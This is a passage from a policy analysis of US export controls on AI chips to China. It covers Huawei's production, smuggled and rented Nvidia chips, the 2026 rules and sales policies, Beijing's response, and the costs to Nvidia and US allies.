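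The only forecasts for the period after 2035 are the dates for EUV, which cover when production might begin but not how many chips would follow. ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV machines, and China would need years to build a comparable number. The head of ASML's estimate of 10 to 15 years, the UBS forecast and the comparison with ASML's history all make it plausible that China will still be behind in 2035, but none of them gives the size of the gap, which could be a factor of two or fifty.

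This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the long-timelines argument against the controls is about those years. Patel and Lambert's warning that China would eventually have more chipmaking capacity than the rest of the world could be right about 2045, but no production model supports or contradicts it. The most detailed model stops in 2028, and its extension to 2030 relies on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

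### The ratio and the amount

China's computing power can grow a lot while its share of the world's total barely changes. On the optimistic assumptions for 2030, Huawei's output grows 14 to 20 times from its 2026 level. If Nvidia keeps quadrupling its output every two years, its output grows 16 times over the same period, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

The ratio matters for a race. If China relied only on its own chips and stayed 25 times behind, the simple delay formula would put it about 17 months behind in both 2026 and 2030, assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year. The leverage that Amodei cares about would not have shrunk much by 2030.

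The amount of computing power matters for particular uses, such as training a large model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 50,000 H100s roughly two months. By rated performance, Huawei's output this year already equals 17 such clusters, and its output in 2030 could equal 240 to 360. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a task needs. If algorithms improve fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a task that takes a million H100s in 2026 would take about 4,000 in 2030.

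Controls on AI chips are therefore already a weak way to keep China from any particular ability that exists today, such as designing a weapon with the help of a current model, and they will get weaker every year. They can continue for much longer to limit how many AI systems China runs compared with the United States. If AI spreads slowly, a Chinese hospital or factory will likewise need a certain amount of computing power, regardless of whether American firms have 25 times as much. Whether it can get that amount also depends on demand from other Chinese users, which production forecasts leave out.

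## Observed effects on Chinese computing power and AI models

Chinese factories supply only part of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. The rest comes from Nvidia chips that the companies bought legally, smuggled in, or rent abroad. After four years of controls, China has much less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind. Supporters of the controls tend to stress the gap in computing power, while critics tend to stress how small the gap between models is.

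### Where China's computing power comes from

By Segal's figures, China had about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States in May 2025. The figures count chips by location, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. They probably also leave out many smuggled chips, since the owners have good reason to hide them. Chinese factories alone could not have supplied a fifth of the US total, because Huawei still makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

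Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If so, closing both routes completely would nearly halve the computing power available to Chinese companies. By the simple delay formula, that would set them back roughly another three and a half months if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

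Legal imports now add very little. Grunewald estimates that mainland China has received only about 40,000 H200s under the policy Trump announced in December 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips equal less than 5% of Huawei's output this year. Earlier legal sales were much larger. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that companies had shipped more than a million AI chips designed for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H20. Many of those chips are probably still in use.

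Renting chips has generally been legal as long as neither their owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. A Chinese company could not avoid this restriction by owning the chips through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries had needed licences since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026).

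Renting chips can be close to owning them. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Megaspeed bought more than three times as many chips as mainland China has received under the H200 licences.

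US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips also ended up in China, which the company denies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips.

Other evidence of smuggling varies enormously in scale:

- C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips.
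- The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, as Quartz reports.
- The Financial Times found at least $1 billion of banned chips reaching China in about three months of 2025, based on contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.
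- A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in a case that led prosecutors to charge a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. Grunewald points out that those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Investigators can document only shipments that leave records, so the small totals are minimums. The large totals depend on inference, and the largest comes from SemiAnalysis.

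### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it into as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. The newest chips draw closer to two kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, which would halve the number.

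Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented some supporting evidence from a comparison of Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. So if a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

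Smuggled servers can appear in these figures because importing them is legal in China if the buyer pays the taxes. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which don't need to be smuggled. Nanos and colleagues therefore divide the value of the trade through Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units, and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000. They argue that only AI servers cost that much, and note that the average jumped in 2026. They estimate that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China this way that year.

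This is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers through Southeast Asia, but it does not establish the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. If each holds eight chips, the total is 220,000 chips, about a seventh of the 1.5 million. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's own tracking of chip production and destinations, which outsiders cannot easily check. The estimate may also cover earlier years, and Nanos and colleagues think the largest flow goes through the United States.

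The $11 billion could also include some legal trade. The 40,000 licensed H200s would fill 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at the same price. An average price also cannot show how many of the servers contained restricted chips. Still, the remaining $9 billion is hundreds of times larger than the shipments C4ADS traced, and too large to dismiss as a record-keeping quirk.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

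BIS issued the new rule on renting, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule regulates the chips and does not make renting out computing power an export in itself. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

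The licence requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips of similar speed. A company just below the threshold would need two to three times as long to train the same model, and more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

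The rule's other main terms are these:

- Data centres that already rented more than this amount to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19, which is February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.
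- The requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media.
- Chip manufacturers and packagers have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to order chips through third countries.

The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police, because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model at different times. A Chinese company might also spread its rentals over many unlinked data centres. The requirement concerns overseas data centres, but Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

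It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese AI, but Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Patel and colleagues argued that such restrictions would be a mistake because, when Chinese companies rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits and the United States can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly.

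That argument is strongest if transformative AI is some way off. Chips sold to China keep working after sales stop, but the United States can cut off access to rented ones. It could therefore allow renting now and end it when AI becomes more dangerous, if it recognises the danger soon enough. Chinese companies would still keep any models they had trained by then.

### Chris Miller's 2025 assessment and what has changed

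Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, concluded in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the controls had a large effect on Chinese chipmaking and on China's sales of AI infrastructure abroad, but little effect on Chinese models.

| | Miller in July 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | Much slower than without the controls | Output is higher than he thought, but still a few percent of Nvidia's |
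| Models | Close to American ones | Still months behind |
| Infrastructure abroad | Almost none | Chinese companies themselves rent Nvidia chips abroad |

SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale. Miller thinks it would then have bought many more and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. He contrasted this with testimony by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

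The actual number was about 800,000, but much of the difference came from TSMC. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC in violation of the controls, according to Patel and colleagues. An Ascend 910C uses two pieces and the older 910B uses one, so the approximately 1.3 million Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2 million pieces. In principle, the stockpile could have supplied all of that silicon, so Miller's low figure for Huawei doesn't undermine his conclusion about Chinese factories.

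He based his finding about infrastructure abroad on Huawei having too few chips to export. The only example he found was an announced deal for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. Since then, Alibaba and others have gone to Southeast Asia to rent Nvidia's chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average falls within the six to 12 months that Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025.

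The index compares only released models, and American companies keep stronger models for internal use, so the real gap may be larger. The same lag in months also represents more progress when AI advances faster. If American companies have doubled their pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a seven-month lag now represents as much progress as a 14-month lag did before.

Chinese companies have trained some capable models without American chips. In May 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter language model, on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips. They reported that it performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. Zhipu's GLM-5 is another example. But DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips suggests that Chinese hardware is not yet a dependable substitute for Nvidia's.

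Other leading Chinese companies seem to use the chips that the controls are supposed to deny them. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

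Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had some reason to complain publicly, but DeepSeek's later behaviour supports his claim. After releasing R1 in early 2025, the company restricted access to its API, from which AI Frontiers infers that it had too few chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, suggested that the chip shortage could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive.

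Yet media reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. Both things can be true because state-owned companies had bought many of the chips and often ran their data centres badly, while DeepSeek needed large, reliable clusters. Miller wondered whether the controls had led some firms to buy chips they did not need, by persuading Chinese leaders that such chips were important, though he considered the evidence weak. Either way, a count of China's chips overstates how much useful work they do.

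### Other explanations for the small gap

The seven-month lag is roughly what one would expect if compute matters and many foreign chips are still getting through, so it doesn't by itself show that the controls failed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the delay formula predicts a lag of about eight months for a country with a fifth as much computing power. It would predict 17 months if Chinese companies had only Huawei's chips and were 25 times behind. The match between the observed lag and the eight-month prediction could be luck, since growth of fourfold a year would give a lag of 14 months for the same fivefold shortage.

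Copying could also produce this lag. If a Chinese company needs about seven months to learn from a new American model, by training on its outputs or working out its methods, the lag will stay near seven months whether China has a fifth or a tenth of America's compute. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether copying or a chip shortage causes the lag.

Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models, and concludes that the controls rest on an outdated view of hardware. But American companies can adopt DeepSeek's published methods and run them on more chips. Efficiency gains explain how China can now build models that a chip shortage would once have prevented, but not why it stays close to American companies, whose methods are also improving.

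Stockpiles delay the effects of the controls. Chinese companies trained their 2023 to 2025 models partly on chips they had bought before each round of tighter controls, and Huawei built its processors from TSMC's silicon. Those supplies wear out, run out or become obsolete, so evidence from the first few years may understate how much the controls will eventually slow China down. Smuggling and renting chips also make the controls look weaker than they would be if the government closed both routes.

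Nobody can observe what would have happened in China without the controls, and the shortage of capital makes it especially hard to estimate. Alibaba's planned AI investment averages about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. That difference in spending alone could explain much of a fivefold gap in compute. But Alibaba might have planned to spend far more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips, and Liang's remark suggests that at least one laboratory would have.

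The effect of the controls is clearest for EUV machines, because SMIC had arranged a purchase and lost it. For AI models, a reasonable guess is that the controls have added between nothing and several months to China's lag.

### What the two gaps mean on short and long timelines

Someone who expects transformative AI by about 2030 may care most about which country builds it first, and could value even the short lead observed so far. A seven-month lead amounts to roughly a fourfold advantage in effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about fifteenfold if it grows a hundredfold. Tighter chip controls will lengthen the lead only if Chinese companies are behind because they lack chips, rather than because copying a model takes time.

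If the outcome depends instead on how many AI systems each country can run, the gap in computing power matters more than the gap between models. People with short timelines then have reason to concentrate on smuggled and rented chips, which supply almost half of China's compute, because enforcement could reduce that supply within months. New equipment controls would take about five years to have a similar effect.

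On a long timeline, a seven-month lag matters little, and the record suggests that chip controls will not keep China from having good AI. They could still slow its use across the Chinese economy. DeepSeek's trouble serving its customers is evidence of such a slowdown, but reports of idle chips suggest that something other than chip supply limits AI use in much of the economy. Equipment controls have a better long-term record, since SMIC has gone seven years without an EUV machine and Chinese output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. That record doesn't show whether the controls have held back Chinese firms that want to use AI. Figures on how busy China's data centres are in 2026 would be better evidence on that question than another comparison of benchmark scores.

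## Market evidence on denying chips or selling them

Since 2025 the United States has tried both denying AI chips to China and selling them. Denying chips is meant to slow China down. Selling them is meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The case for selling assumes that China will try less hard to replace American chips if it can buy them. The H20 and the H200 provide a rough test of this assumption, because Washington blocked sales of both chips and then allowed them.

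### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export limits. It has slightly more memory than the H100 but much less processing power. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* says Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit, and argues that the government punished the company for following its rules.

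The administration authorised licensed H20 sales that August. Chinese officials and state media responded by warning against reliance on American chips, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

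The H20 was not a fair test of the sales strategy because it was a weakened chip and Chinese buyers had just seen Washington cut off the supply without much warning. The H200 is a better test because Chinese chips do not yet match it.

### The terms of the H200 sales

The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, according to JD Supra. That includes the H200 and a rival chip from the American company AMD, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The main conditions are these:

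- **Payment:** The government collects a 25% duty when the chips enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026) explains that chips sent directly from other countries still face a presumption of refusal.
- **Volume:** Exports to China may not exceed half of the amount sold to American customers.
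- **Supply:** Exporters must certify that there are enough of the chips in the United States and that production for China will not divert factory capacity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- **Checks:** Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

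Brookings notes that some commentators regard the payment as an illegal fee for a licence. The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The official reason for the policy, given by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, was that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The checks may keep chips out of military laboratories, but they cannot stop the Chinese military from using a commercial model that a Chinese company trained on American chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), a commentary for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that DeepSeek appears repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents.

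### How Beijing responded

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, American regulators wanted Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad.

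Beijing relaxed its position a little in July. Officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models. They wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

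In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain why. Nvidia may have seen little point in sending more while so many were waiting.

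Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter to October 25. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 48,000 chips, close to Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 in mainland China. But the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion even at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales yet, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number.

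If the number is right, Beijing was holding back computing power equal to about two thirds of Huawei's output this year. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within two years would probably want those chips immediately. Beijing may have felt able to wait because Chinese companies also rent and smuggle chips, or it may have been bargaining for better terms. Still, its behaviour is consistent with preparing for a long competition.

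### Does access reduce the drive for self-sufficiency?

According to Bresnick, the Chinese government told data centre operators in 2026 to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. This contradicts the sales strategy's prediction that China will put less effort into its own chips once it can buy American ones. Bresnick calls China's policy a portfolio approach, in which it buys American chips for its most demanding work while it builds an industry to replace them. Selling China more chips helps it do that work and does not stop it from building the industry.

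Chinese companies behaved differently from their government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500s, professional workstation cards weak enough to comply with the controls. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total Chinese orders above 6 million, which would cost $68 billion at about $11,400 each.

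The orders probably exaggerate demand, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. The orders may also reflect a shortage more than a preference for Nvidia. Chinese companies had avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Its price in China has since doubled, according to the Korean report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). The buyers mainly want the new cards for inference, which Beijing would like them to run on Chinese chips.

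Access to American chips can still attract Chinese companies, but it has not changed the government's plans. Beijing can refuse imports, so the companies' preferences matter less. This is strong evidence that Washington cannot restore China's dependence by reopening sales.

This is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Washington had never restricted chips. By 2025 Beijing had watched the United States tighten its rules repeatedly, so it had good reason to treat any new supply as temporary. An offer that Washington can withdraw is less likely to change China's investment plans than decades of reliable trade. Supporters of selling can also argue that their strategy was never properly tested, because the sales were capped, subject to duties and limited to older chips.

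### Whether the controls caused China's chip programme

China's chip programme predates the controls. FDD points to a national chip investment fund created in 2014 and to the 2015 plan *Made in China 2025*, which called for breakthroughs in chip design and packaging. By ITIF's figures, the government put 139 billion yuan into a first investment round in 2014, 204 billion into another in 2019 and 344 billion into a third in 2024.

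We cannot tell from these figures how much the controls accelerated the programme. The third round was much larger than the second, but the second was already much larger than the first. American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had also begun by 2019, so only the first round clearly came before them.

ITIF cites Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence of acceleration. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and had a slightly better version, the 910B, by 2022. This shows that losing a supplier gave Huawei a reason to develop another. But the Ascend's later growth relied partly on silicon from TSMC, so Chinese manufacturing does not account for all of it.

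The controls probably had more effect on Chinese buyers than on the government's goals. A plan to replace imports does not make a private company buy a worse chip, and Nvidia still had 66% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, a decade after the first fund. Once companies could not count on Nvidia, they had a reason to order Huawei's chips and adapt their software to them. DeepSeek did so with its V4 model, released in April 2026, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to prepare its hardware.

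That kind of experience is hard to reverse, because programmers who have learned Huawei's software can keep using it even if Nvidia returns. China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably gave its chipmakers customers sooner, but nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner.

Bresnick thinks strict controls would do little to speed up the programme now, because China already expects to lose access at any time. Someone could therefore believe that the 2022 controls were a mistake and still oppose lifting them.

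### Nvidia's share and Huawei's orders

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in the spring that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein analysts expected a share of about 8% in the coming years, and blamed both American restrictions and Beijing's push for Chinese suppliers.

Over the same period, Huawei's AI chip business grew rapidly. The company expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it has already received. Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, close to the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expects on average, so Nvidia's share was well above zero for at least a few months. Huang's figure also leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad.

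More Nvidia sales to China this year would not necessarily have reduced Huawei's. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, and the price of its latest chip has reportedly risen by about 20%. A shortage of memory and factory capacity limits its output, so an H200 sold to China in 2026 would mostly add to the country's computing power and displace few Chinese chips. Nvidia sales could take customers from Huawei once it has chips to spare, but Beijing could protect it by limiting imports.

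Imports could still weaken Huawei's incentive to invest in new production, because factories take years to pay for themselves. Investors might put less money into Chinese chips if they expected Nvidia to return permanently. But state funding and rules on domestic purchases reduce that risk for Chinese companies, and Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard to believe that Nvidia's return would be permanent.

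Many of the claims in this debate come from people with money at stake. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200, and in April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. When Chinese buyers rushed to order its workstation cards, the company blamed "outdated" rules, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Huawei benefits from appearing to be a dependable replacement. The companies' reported sales may still be accurate, but their financial interests are a reason to be careful with their forecasts and explanations.

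### What the controls have cost American companies

The clearest cost is the $5.5 billion Nvidia lost when the H20 restrictions suddenly closed the Chinese market, for which it had designed the chip. It lost more in sales it never made. Huang estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, but the company was arguing for access and had reason to choose a high number. The estimate also depends on Beijing allowing the purchases.

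Even so, Nvidia has grown quickly without China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the $57.0 billion it reported a year earlier. The increase was larger than Huang's estimate for a whole year of Chinese sales.

Nvidia might have grown even faster with Chinese customers, so its growth alone does not show that the controls cost it little. They did cost it little, mainly because supply was short. In late 2025 cloud companies were renting out all the Nvidia chips they had, and a lack of power, memory and factory capacity limited further growth. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other buyers, a ban on selling to China costs it only the difference in price.

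Washington allows sales of the workstation cards, but Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had ordered. By November, Chinese companies expected to receive only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of their orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia is expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next generation of AI chips.

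ITIF worries that lost revenue will leave American companies with less to spend on research. The concern makes sense in principle, because Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. At that margin, $50 billion of Chinese sales would bring in about $37 billion, roughly equal to Nvidia's current annual operating expenses, which include research. But Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter alone, so lack of money is not what limits its research today.

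This reassurance applies to Nvidia's chips in a boom. Smaller chip designers may have fewer other customers. The controls also impose costs on American and allied makers of chipmaking machines, as ITIF acknowledges, though it supports restricting those machines. ITIF treats chips differently because it thinks China can replace them more easily than the machines needed to make them.

### Why the cost depends on the timeline

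If demand for AI chips falls, sales to other customers could stop offsetting Nvidia's lost sales to China. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three times its current quarterly revenue. If American customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for many of those supplies, and it would badly want Chinese buyers for the surplus.

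Nvidia does not expect this soon. It forecasts revenue growth of about 70% in the fiscal year that covers most of 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). But forecasts made late in a boom are a poor guide to the next ten years.

Even without a slump, new factories and power stations could eventually end the shortage. Nvidia could then supply China without taking chips from anyone else, and each year of restrictions would cost it real sales. Suppose that Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is worth $50 billion a year, that other customers replace all of those sales for three years, and that nobody replaces them after that. The cumulative loss would then depend heavily on how long the controls last and on how much Beijing would let its companies buy:

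| Controls last | Lost sales if Beijing allows all purchases | Lost sales if Beijing allows a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | None |
| 5 years | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 years | $350 billion | $70 billion |
| 20 years | $850 billion | $170 billion |

These sums are only illustrative and leave out market growth, which would raise the cost, and competition from better Chinese chips, which would lower it. The cost of American policy does not include sales that Beijing would have blocked anyway. The column for a fifth roughly reflects 2026, when American licences may have allowed up to a million chips but Beijing considered approving fewer than 200,000.

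The timeline also affects demand for chips. If transformative AI arrives soon, companies will probably want every chip they can get, and keeping chips from China will cost Nvidia little. If AI progress disappoints, American companies will probably buy fewer chips, and losing Chinese sales will cost Nvidia much more. The controls are therefore likely to cost the most when they do the least good. A slow rollout of AI makes a slump in demand more likely, though companies could instead keep buying chips steadily for decades.

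For the same reason, Nvidia's excellent results in 2026 are weak evidence about the cost of a long-term policy. They show what the controls cost during an AI boom with a severe chip shortage.

### Selling AI systems to other countries

The United States is also trying to replace Chinese customers and compete with Chinese suppliers by selling to other countries. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Federal agencies can help with the financing.

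The programme applies the logic of the sales strategy to countries that are more likely to accept it. Governments in Africa and Latin America usually have no chip industry to protect, so American supply could shape their choices for years. Like other arguments for diffusion, the case for the programme does not depend on short timelines, because early customers may keep buying services and replacement chips for decades.

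The programme faces little Chinese competition for now, because Huawei has few chips to export. ITIF warned in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule's caps on chip exports to 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, would create openings for Chinese companies. The administration dropped the rule before that prediction could be tested.

Security rules work against efforts to sell American chips abroad. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips makes it harder to sell advanced chips to five countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America, even though BIS said in announcing it that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The rule also exempts companies with American headquarters, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. A country that wants to own its computing power may find these terms less attractive than an offer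 of chips without such restrictions.

Other markets may also be unable to replace China for long. Europe plans to spend €30 billion on large AI data centres, but most of that money is not yet in place (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Some of it would have to go to buildings and power, but even if Europe spent it all on Nvidia's chips, it would cover less than a year of the Chinese sales that Huang says Nvidia is missing.

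## The record of costs to allies

Many of the companies that have to turn away Chinese customers are not American. The controls depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because China could otherwise buy from them what American companies are not allowed to sell. These suppliers include ASML, TSMC, the Korean memory makers, and Japan's Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Nikon and ASML are the only companies outside China that make immersion DUV machines, and Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in etching and several other chipmaking steps.

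American toolmakers lose Chinese sales too, but the United States gets more in return. It is home to the companies that build the leading AI models and gain most from a longer lead over China. The Netherlands and Japan have no AI industry of that size and little say over how long the controls last. If Washington decides that AI is taking longer than expected and keeps the controls for another ten years, ASML could lose Chinese sales for all of that time.

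### The 2023 agreement

The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion DUV machines that September. Neither government named China in its rules.

Chinese chipmakers responded to the controls by buying the equipment they still could. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, and Tokyo Electron made more than 40% of its sales there in the year to March 2024. The companies might have sold even more without the restrictions, but those figures show no clear loss.

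The agreement also left gaps. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* explains that the three countries use different equipment lists, definitions of restricted customers and maintenance rules. A Chinese company can therefore buy from the supplier with the loosest rules, or put a machine in an older factory that the controls do not cover. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that American toolmakers complain they still face stricter limits than their foreign rivals.

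### How the Diffusion Rule divided allies

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 affected countries that buy AI chips. It sorted them into three tiers:

- **Top tier:** The United States and 18 partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit.
- **Middle tier:** About 120 countries faced caps. The standard cap was roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, or twice that if the government signed a security agreement with Washington.
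- **Bottom tier:** China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none.

Ten European Union members were in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle one, although most of the 17 are also NATO allies. A Polish company would have had to compete for a share of a national quota, while a German rival could order freely. Poland's standard three-year quota was about the number of Nvidia chips that DeepSeek alone reportedly had. The European Commission immediately objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

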